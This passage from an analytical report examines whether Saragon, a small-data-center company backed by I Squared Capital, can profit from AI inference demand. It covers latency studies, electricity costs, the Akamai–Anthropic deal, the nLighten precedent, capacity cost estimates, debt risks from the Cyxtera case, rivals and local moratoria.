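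Demand also rises and falls with the time of day. Xia and colleagues studied a public log of chatbot conversations and found that load varied by a factor of 2.9 to 32.6 within a single region, but by only 1.29 across five regions combined. It cost 40.5% less to buy enough chips for the combined peak than for each region's own peak. Their system, which sends each request to the nearest region unless that region is overloaded, cut the total cost of serving by 25% in tests on real workloads.

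Those savings came from regions around the world with very different busy hours. Saragon's nine markets are at most three hours apart in local time, so a provider using them would save less by sharing the load. The study still supports having machines in several regions rather than at a single giant site, as long as the regions can share the load, and Xia and colleagues treat the nearest region as the best first choice.

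Large sites also suit the largest models because a single copy can need many chips. An average Saragon building can power at most 28 GB300 racks, so if a provider spread each copy over four racks, the building could run seven copies and nothing else. A provider with hundreds of racks on a large campus can reassign them as demand shifts between models. *WANSpec* (Martin and Dogar, 2026) noted that Amazon's cloud offered the large Claude Opus 4.1 from only three of its regions, while the smaller Claude Haiku was much more widely available. Small sites are therefore better suited to small models.

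### When the nearest data center is slower

Martin and Dogar, of Tufts University, also measured how much distance matters in practice. They sent very short requests from seven Amazon cloud regions around the world to Claude 3 Haiku in six regions, and measured how long the first token took to arrive. They repeated this 40 times every 15 minutes for three days in August 2025 and ran the experiment again in January 2026, collecting more than 900,000 timings in all.

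The typical request got the fastest response from a nearby region. But for users in London, Virginia and Oregon, the time within which 95% of answers began was shortest when the request went to another continent. Network connection times stayed steady, so the most likely explanation is that requests were waiting for busy chips. Martin and Dogar could not see inside Amazon's system to confirm this, and they tested only one small, fairly old model.

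Even so, their result weakens the assumption that a closer site is always faster, because an idle chip in Kentucky can respond sooner than a busy one in Burbank. Supporters can also use the result, since adding chips anywhere, including in Saragon's buildings, would shorten the queue. Users would then benefit mainly from the extra capacity rather than the shorter distance.

Amazon already lets customers choose between a service that may run their requests in any of its commercial regions worldwide and one that keeps them within a chosen part of the world, according to *HACO* (2026). Customers who pick the worldwide option accept that their requests may travel farther in exchange for a better chance of finding a free chip.

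Martin and Dogar propose a way for small data centers to do part of the inference. In a common technique called speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The small model could run in a less busy data center with older chips. When they tried this with two data centers on the US East Coast, they moved half of the guessing out of the busy site and slightly reduced the total time. The benefit shrank as the distance grew, so the method would best suit a small data center close to a large one. Saragon's Chicago site, near New Carlisle, fits that description, but an AI company would first have to adopt the method.

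### Cheaper electricity farther away

If 20 or 40 milliseconds of delay rarely matters, an AI company can put its chips where power is cheap. *AI Greenferencing* (Reddy, Palak and colleagues, 2025) studied an extreme version of this at Microsoft, in which inference would run at wind farms. It found more than 640 gigawatts of large wind farms worldwide within a 50-millisecond round trip of a Microsoft data center. About 77% of that capacity was within 20 milliseconds, a delay that would lengthen the wait for the first token by only 1% to 8%.

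They put the price of wind power at about 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour at the source, compared with 8.5 cents for the average US business customer and 24.4 cents in California. Five years of electricity for a $30,000 NVIDIA H100 chip would cost about 12% of the chip's price at the US average, and up to 36% in California. Three of Saragon's ten buildings are in California, although Anaheim and Burbank have city-owned utilities that set their own rates.

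A tenant there could therefore pay thousands of dollars extra per chip to be close to its users. That may be worthwhile for a voice service but is hard to justify for overnight document processing. Wind farms produce less power when the wind drops, so Reddy and colleagues propose installing far fewer chips than a wind farm's peak output could run and sending requests elsewhere when the power falls. They tested the software with recorded requests and wind data, so the scheme is still a proposal. Saragon can offer steady grid power in existing buildings, and companies short of capacity may accept a higher price for that.

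The power shortage is a good argument for Saragon's buildings, but it has little to do with being near users. An AI company that takes 3 MW in Stockton because it can't get 3 MW elsewhere is paying for the grid connection. Unlike an advantage based on distance to users, that advantage will fade if large new campuses relieve the shortage.

### Privacy, company systems and video

*Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons for local inference besides speed: keeping sensitive data close to its source, and working without an internet connection. Both apply mainly to phones, vehicles and servers on a company's own premises. A hospital that uses a colocation building across town still sends its records off the premises. If its internet connection fails, it can't reach that building or a more distant one unless it has a separate private line.

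Data rules seldom require a data center to be in the same city as its users. HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, governs how organizations protect medical records, and ITAR, the US rules on exporting defense technology, restricts foreign access to technical data. A secure site in Indiana could satisfy either as well as one in Maryland. Some companies may still want their own locked cabinets rather than a shared cloud, but any colocation operator could provide them.

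Being close to the data center matters a great deal for one privacy technique. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes running part of a model on the customer's own computer and the rest in a remote data center. The two parts have to exchange data for every token, so the network delay recurs throughout the answer and accounts for 78% of the time per token. For a small model, the paper projects about 8 tokens per second with an 80-millisecond round trip and 16 with a 20-millisecond one. The technique is still a research design, but if it were widely adopted, nearby data centers would have a strong selling point.

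A more ordinary reason to choose a local site is to connect AI servers directly to a company's own systems. If a bank keeps its databases in a Saragon building, it can run a cable to AI servers in the next room instead of sending data over the internet to a distant site and back. This works only if the bank's systems are already in the building or the bank is willing to move them there. Buildings that stood largely unused for a decade start with few such customers, though the fiber networks already inside may help attract them.

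The cost of moving data depends on the type of data. A thousand words of text take up about 6 kilobytes, so sending them across the country costs almost nothing. A security camera that sends 5 megabits per second produces about 54 gigabytes a day, and a thousand cameras produce 54 terabytes a day. Cloud companies often charge customers to take data out, so analyzing the video nearby and sending on only the alerts could save money. Most of the saving would come from avoiding those fees, because a thousand cameras need only 5 gigabits per second and a single wavelength on a modern fiber can carry 100 gigabits per second or more. The customer could also avoid the fees by renting space in a data center farther away.

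### What AI companies are buying

Akamai, which stores copies of websites on servers around the world so that they load quickly, is the best-known advocate of running AI across many sites. In March, Akamai (2026) announced a system that directs AI work among large central sites, regional sites and 4,400 small edge sites. The system is meant to balance delay, cost and performance, so even Akamai does not expect all AI work to run at the edge. *InFactPlanner* (2026) similarly forecasts that giant sites will handle both training and inference, while many small and medium-sized ones will serve agents and machines that need quick responses.

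On September 24, Akamai announced that Anthropic had committed to buy about $11.6 billion of its cloud services over seven years. The deal is weaker evidence for I Squared's argument than it looks. Riley reports that the capacity will come from Akamai's distributed network, but the contract is built around central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers, and large AI models mostly run on other chips. Agents use CPUs to run code, search files and operate other software, which may be why Anthropic needs so many. The reported terms also don't require Akamai to put the CPUs near users.

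Most of the money is also still to come. Nordqvist (2026), in *Akamai's 11.6 billion dollar Anthropic deal*, reports that Akamai expects to begin service in late 2027 and eventually earn about $1.7 billion a year from the contract, provided it delivers the capacity and keeps it available. Akamai expects to spend about $5.5 billion on equipment and other capital costs first. Anthropic can add up to $9 billion in purchases. It also received a warrant, a right to buy Akamai shares at a fixed price, which could give it a stake of up to about 5% if it buys the full amount. The warrant may have made the offer more attractive, so the size of the contract is an imperfect measure of how much Anthropic values Akamai's locations.

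Akamai has concentrated some of its own AI hardware too. In another March announcement, Akamai (2026) described a four-year, $200 million agreement with a large US technology company. That customer will use a cluster of several thousand NVIDIA chips in a single data center designed for high-density power, along with services on Akamai's distributed network.

Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, is also putting far more money into big campuses than into its contract with Akamai. Its Hawesville lease covers more than seven times the power of all ten Saragon buildings and should bring the campus's owner, TeraWulf, about $19 billion over 20 years. Anthropic has also agreed to spend $45 billion on AI computing at a campus in West Virginia, according to *Akamai signs $11.6 billion cloud deal with Anthropic*, a Reuters report published by KSL. These sites may do training as well as inference,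 so the totals don't show where Anthropic will answer its users' requests.

The ordinary processors may be the most useful part of the Akamai contract for Saragon. Servers that use them usually draw much less power per rack than the latest AI systems, so Saragon could house them with far less rebuilding. A company that needs large numbers of these servers in many cities could be a good tenant, whether or not AI models move closer to their users.

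## How I Squared plans to build a company with up to $1 billion

I Squared promised Saragon up to $1 billion, more than four times what it paid Cogent for the buildings. It has not published a budget or timetable, but its announcements and an earlier company it built in Europe give a fair idea of how it plans to use the money.

### What the $1 billion covers

I Squared has not disclosed whether the $1 billion includes the $225 million purchase price. According to *Kirkland Represents I Squared Capital on Launch of U.S. AI Inference* (2026), a notice from I Squared's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis, the money is for "targeted capital investment, customer-led expansion and additional acquisitions". The word "additional" suggests that the first purchase is separate, as does "a further $1 billion" in Reuters' *I Squared bets on AI inference with $225 million data center buy* (2026). But the lawyers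 also describe the commitment as money "to build the platform", which could include buying the first ten data centers. Cogent Communications mentioned only the $225 million in its notice of the closing. If I Squared spends the maximum, Saragon will receive between $775 million and $1 billion more.

Committed capital is money an investor has agreed to provide when needed. Investors in an infrastructure fund promise it money, which its managers collect in stages as they find things to buy. I Squared's commitment to Saragon probably works in a similar way, with Saragon proposing projects and I Squared paying for those it approves. Because the commitment is for "up to" $1 billion, I Squared could spend $300 million, decide that the remaining projects weren't good enough, and stop without breaking its promise.

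The round $1 billion figure also looks more like a budget than the total of a list of projects. I Squared set the same ceiling twice in July, for planned investments in digital infrastructure and in district cooling at companies owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, according to MEED's *I Squared eyes $2bn deployment across PIF portfolio* (2026).

### How the method worked in Europe

I Squared has done something similar before with nLighten, a European company that runs small data centers near cities. nLighten started by buying ten data centers in Germany from Exa Infrastructure, a fiber network operator that I Squared also owned. Saragon's buildings also came from a network operator.

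I Squared's next step is to put the buildings in a separate company with its own managers. That company can hire a sales force, sign leases and borrow money, and an investor can later sell it whole. The managers then add capacity, ideally after a customer has signed for it, which is what I Squared means by "customer-led expansion". This avoids paying for rooms that stay empty, but the customer has to wait for construction. STL Partners (2026), a technology consultancy, found that colocation companies need firmer customer commitments before a cooling upgrade than the largest technology companies do, because the latter can count on their own demand.

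Buying more sites is faster. nLighten added six in France, one in Amsterdam and ten in Britain, then seven more from Exa, according to DCD's *nLighten acquires seven data centers from Exa Infrastructure*. That brought its total to 34 by the year after its launch. A larger company can spread the cost of managers and salespeople over more buildings. It may also sell for a higher multiple of its earnings than a single building would. If I Squared bought sites at 12 times their yearly earnings and sold the group at 18 times, it would make a 50% gain even if earnings never grew.

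Once tenants are paying rent, the company can borrow against it. In March 2026 nLighten took out a loan of £85 million ($112 million), according to Proximo's *nLighten closes £85m UK data centre financing* (2026). Nine British sites secured the loan, with a total of 10 megawatts and room to grow to more than 20, according to Sidley (2026), the law firm that advised the lenders. The lenders agreed to provide about $11 million per existing megawatt, well over twice what I Squared paid Cogent per megawatt, so they were presumably also counting on the expansion.

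Finally, the investor sells the company or refinances it. Refinancing here means taking out a larger loan against the now more valuable business and paying some of the cash to the investor, who keeps the business. Funds managed by the Australian firm Macquarie reached this stage with the $40 billion sale of Aligned Data Centers, according to Telecompaper.

nLighten is good evidence that I Squared can assemble such a company and persuade lenders to back it. It is weaker evidence that the method makes money. I Squared still backed nLighten in March, so the final price is unknown, and half of the 34 sites came from a sister company rather than from outside sellers.

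### Saragon's managers, staff and customers

Orlando, the chief executive, spent nearly six years running Seaborn Networks, which operates an undersea cable between Brazil and the United States. Kevin Dalton, the president, has more than 30 years of experience in data center development, according to *$1B Capital Commitment Launches Phoenix-Based Data Center Firm*. His previous job was at Cumulus Data, the data center division of the power company Talen Energy.

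Saragon expects to have 160 to 180 employees by the end of 2027, including 50 to 60 at its headquarters in the Phoenix building, according to Phoenix Business Journal. If it bought no more buildings by then, the other nine would have about 11 to 14 employees each. That is a reasonable number for buildings that house customers' computers, since keeping one person on site day and night takes about five employees.

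It is also expensive for buildings that are mostly empty. If each person costs $100,000 a year including benefits, which is a guess, the payroll would be $16 million to $18 million, more than twice Cogent's direct expenses for the ten sites. Saragon must be planning either to fill a lot of space by the end of 2027 or to own more buildings.

Orlando told Phoenix Business Journal that data centers below about 15 MW are "an uncovered market", while many of Arizona's large developments are 50 MW or more. He is right that the biggest developers have little interest in sites this small. But colocation companies have long run small data centers in cities as their ordinary business, and several of these companies are expanding.

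Saragon also sells ordinary colocation, and Orlando calls AI inference only the "newest driver" of demand. The plan is therefore safer but less distinctive than the publicity about AI suggests.

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Saragon had signed a new customer, bought another data center or spent any of the promised money on upgrades. County records show a July purchase in Phoenix, but that building was one of the original ten. Saragon launched only in August, and colocation companies often keep their customers' names private, so the lack of news is not yet a bad sign.

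### How many megawatts $1 billion could add

Upgrading the existing buildings would cost far less than $1 billion. They have about 38 MW for computers, after allowing for cooling. STL Partners' *The retrofitting roadmap* puts the cost of adding liquid cooling at about $2 million per megawatt, which would come to $76 million for all ten sites. GIXtools' *Moving AI workloads off the cloud* puts the cost of retrofitting a data center at $4 million to $8 million per megawatt, which would come to about $150 million to $300 million for the ten.

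The higher range may be more realistic here. Cogent put only about $30 million directly into these ten buildings, according to MarketBeat, so it probably left much of the expensive work to the next owner.

This spending would make the existing capacity usable for AI but wouldn't add more, so Saragon has to build or buy data centers to grow. New data centers in the United States and Canada cost between $8.9 million and $23.3 million per megawatt, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*, which cites Cushman & Wakefield. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* forecasts a worldwide average of $11.3 million per megawatt for 2026.

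The table assumes that Saragon first spends $152 million on its existing buildings, at $4 million per megawatt, and puts the rest into growth. For older buildings, it uses the $5.9 million that I Squared paid Cogent per megawatt of power for computers, plus another $4 million per megawatt for the retrofit.

| How Saragon grows | Cost per MW | MW added if the $1 billion excludes the purchase price | MW added if it includes the price |
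|---|---|---|---|
| Buys and retrofits older buildings | $9.9 million | 86 | 63 |
| Builds at JLL's average cost | $11.3 million | 75 | 55 |
| Builds at the lowest North American cost | $8.9 million | 95 | 70 |
| Builds at the highest North American cost | $23.3 million | 36 | 27 |

Saragon could add an estimated 55 to 85 MW of new capacity. With the existing 38 MW, it would have roughly 90 to 125 MW for computers, about a tenth of the New Carlisle campus's estimated capacity in November. If Saragon borrowed a dollar for each dollar from I Squared, it could add about twice as much new capacity.

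Three of Saragon's ten buildings are in Chicago and Los Angeles, which are among the most expensive places to build, according to CRE Daily. Texas is among the cheapest. Expanding where the company already has buildings could therefore cost anywhere from the bottom of the range to near the top.

Building new capacity would also take time. CRE Daily reports waits of 60 to 100 weeks for generators and 68 to 113 weeks for one common type of transformer. If Saragon had ordered both when it launched, they would arrive between late 2027 and late 2028. Buying a working building avoids most of that wait, which is another reason to expect acquisitions.

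Cogent's 14 unsold sites are obvious candidates. The largest, in Fort Worth, has 14 MW, just under Orlando's limit. Saragon would also already know how Cogent converts telephone buildings. Cogent has not identified the bidders for the four sites it was negotiating to sell in November.

### Empty space, debt and other risks

Demand for data centers looks very strong. Only 1% of North American capacity was vacant in 2025, according to JLL figures cited in GlobeSt's *North American data center vacancy to remain zero for several years* (2026). Most tenants signing leases were reserving space for 2027 or 2028, which suits a company that wants to build after the customer signs.

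But the same analysis found that the little space still available was in blocks too small and scattered for large installations. Saragon mostly has this kind of space to sell. A customer that needs 50 MW can't use ten 5 MW buildings in nine markets, even if space is scarce elsewhere, so Saragon needs customers who want a few megawatts or less.

Demand may also weaken before I Squared is ready to sell. The law firm Foley surveyed people in the industry for its *2026 Data Center Development Report* (2026), and more than 60% of them expected a "strategic correction" in the data center market by 2030.

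A half-empty building earns much less than half as much as a full one because most of its expenses stay the same. Suppose an average Saragon building has 3.8 MW for computers and cost $30 million, including $2 million per megawatt for liquid cooling. Tenants pay for their own electricity plus $150 a month for each kilowatt, and staff, repairs and taxes cost $2.5 million a year. The rent and expenses are assumptions chosen to show how the return changes.

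| | Full | Half full |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rent | $6.8 million | $3.4 million |
| Left after expenses | $4.3 million | $0.9 million |
| Return on $30 million, with no loan | 14% | 3% |
| Left after interest of 8% on a $15 million loan | $3.1 million | -$0.3 million |
| Return on the owner's $15 million | 21% | -2% |

Borrowing raises the owner's return from 14% to 21% if the building is full. If it is half full, its income can't cover the interest. A retrofit costing $8 million per megawatt would cut the full building's return without a loan from 14% to about 8%.

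The work is also harder while customers are using the building. STL Partners' *The hidden economics of liquid-cooled data centre retrofits* lists leaks, dust, vibration and power disturbances among the risks of converting a working data center. The operator may have to move customers' computers and convert one hall at a time. This makes Saragon's emptier buildings easier to convert, though they bring in less rent during the work.

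Cyxtera shows how debt can ruin a company of this kind even when it has plenty of customers. A group led by two investment firms, Medina Capital and BC Partners, formed it by buying the telephone company CenturyLink's data centers for $2.15 billion. By 2022 it had 2,300 customers and $746 million in revenue, according to Data Center Frontier's *Colocation Provider Cyxtera Files for Chapter 11 Bankruptcy*. Then interest rates rose. Its yearly interest bill went from $35.9 million in early 2022 to $75.7 million a year later, with about $1 billion of loans due in 2024, according to ElevenFlo's *Brookfield Buys Cyxtera Data Centers for $775M*.

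Cyxtera filed for bankruptcy in June 2023. The investment firm Brookfield agreed to buy nearly all its assets for $775 million, according to Data Center Frontier's *Brookfield Acquires Substantially All of Cyxtera's Data Center Assets for $775 Million* (2023). That was a little over a third of what the founders had paid for the CenturyLink portfolio.

Saragon starts in a safer position than Cyxtera did. Cyxtera leased most of its data centers, according to Bisnow's *Troubled Data Center Provider Cyxtera Files For Bankruptcy*, so it owed rent to landlords as well as interest to lenders. I Squared's side owns Saragon's buildings outright, and the purchase did not depend on a loan. The danger would come if Saragon later borrowed heavily before its rents were secure.

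I Squared also needs someone to sell to. Private equity firms invested $45.7 billion in US data centers in 2025, the most in at least five years, according to S&P Global's *Private equity investment surge sends US data center deals to 5-year high* (2026). But the planned purchase of Aligned accounted for $40 billion of that. The remaining $5.7 billion, enough for only a handful of billion-dollar sales a year, is a better guide to the market for a company of Saragon's size.

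### I Squared's larger bet in Brazil

Besides small data centers, I Squared has bought Elea, which has nine campuses across Brazil and land with more than 300 MW of power. The purchase was complete by June 3, when Elea Data Centers (2026) announced a new board that included I Squared directors. Elea is also developing more than 1,000 MW that will need over $10 billion, according to I Squared Capital, which did not say how much it would provide.

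The plans for Elea are nearly the opposite of those for Saragon. Elea wants to build very large sites for cloud and AI companies, including a planned 3,000 MW development in Rio de Janeiro, and I Squared expects it to serve training as well as inference. Cheap renewable power is part of the attraction and can draw customers from other countries. If AI computing stays on giant campuses, Elea could benefit while Saragon struggles to find AI tenants. I Squared's investors therefore depend less than Saragon does on the argument about distance being right.

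### Rivals with similar plans

Element Critical has a plan much like Saragon's and started earlier. In December 2025 its owner, the investment company Safanad, launched a US data center platform with the investment firms 26North and Arctos and the energy trader Mercuria. Safanad said the venture had $1 billion from US institutional investors and would serve AI inference and other demand. It did not say whether the $1 billion included the first buildings, so the figure is hard to compare with the up to $1 billion planned for Saragon.

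The new venture began with two data centers, in Houston and Austin. Safanad's announcement, *Element Critical Launches New Data Center Platform*, calls this an acquisition, but Safanad already owned both buildings (Oladimeji, 2025, *Element Critical Announces New Data Center Platform in US*). The new partners invested in existing sites under a new ownership structure. Banks also arranged loans for the transaction, so the venture had debt from the start.

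Element Critical has operated data centers since 2014, while Saragon is still hiring, and the two compete directly in Houston and Chicago. In November 2025 Element Critical began building a 10 MW hall in Houston, with the first 4.5 MW due by the end of 2026 (Element Critical, 2025). The 20,000-square-foot hall will have 500 watts per square foot. Saragon's colocation space averages about 150, counting only power for computers. A customer with the newest AI racks would probably prefer the new hall, unless Saragon offered a lower price or could deliver sooner.

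Centersquare, which Brookfield formed by combining Cyxtera's business with another operator, is much larger. It bought ten data centers in the United States and Canada for $1 billion in October 2025, bringing its total to 80, according to *Centersquare Announces $1 Billion Data Center Expansion with 10 New Acquisitions* (Parvathy S, 2025). The average price was $100 million per data center, compared with $22.5 million for the Cogent buildings. If Saragon has to pay similar prices for established data centers, $1 billion will only double its number of sites.

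### Local limits on new data centers

Opposition to new data centers has spread across the United States. Opponents object to how much power and water the buildings use and how few permanent jobs they create, according to Phoenix Business Journal. In October 2026 the trade publication DCD reported that a Virginia state senator had proposed a three-year statewide moratorium. Saragon has no buildings in Virginia, but the state has more data centers than any other, so the moratorium, if passed, would push some demand elsewhere.

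A moratorium usually stops a local government from approving new projects for a set time. A data center that already operates legally can normally stay open, and its owner often needs only ordinary building permits to replace equipment inside. This gives Saragon an advantage over a developer with an empty lot. If several cities stopped approving new data centers, tenants there would have to compete for space in existing ones, and rents would rise.

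The advantage is much smaller for expansions. A larger building, a new substation or more diesel generators may need the same approvals as a new data center. Even a cooling upgrade can bring objections if it puts noisy equipment outdoors. Cogent advertised the Phoenix lot as having commercial zoning that allowed "potential expansion", but permission to use land for a data center doesn't guarantee permission to enlarge one. Saragon could therefore struggle to add the megawatts that would justify much of the $1 billion, even if it finds it easy to convert the rooms it has.

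Oxford Economics' *Tech companies shift metro strategy for new data centers* (2026) found that many large developers are also responding by leaving cities for less populated areas, to avoid local opposition and rising utility costs. That leaves Saragon with fewer new competitors in places like Chicago and Atlanta. It also means many of the biggest users of computing are willing to put their machines farther from their customers, which is the opposite of what I Squared expects for inference.

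Limits on construction would make Saragon's ten buildings more valuable, but they would also raise the price of further acquisitions. I Squared gains most from local limits if it buys before they take effect, and so far it has paid for only the first ten buildings.
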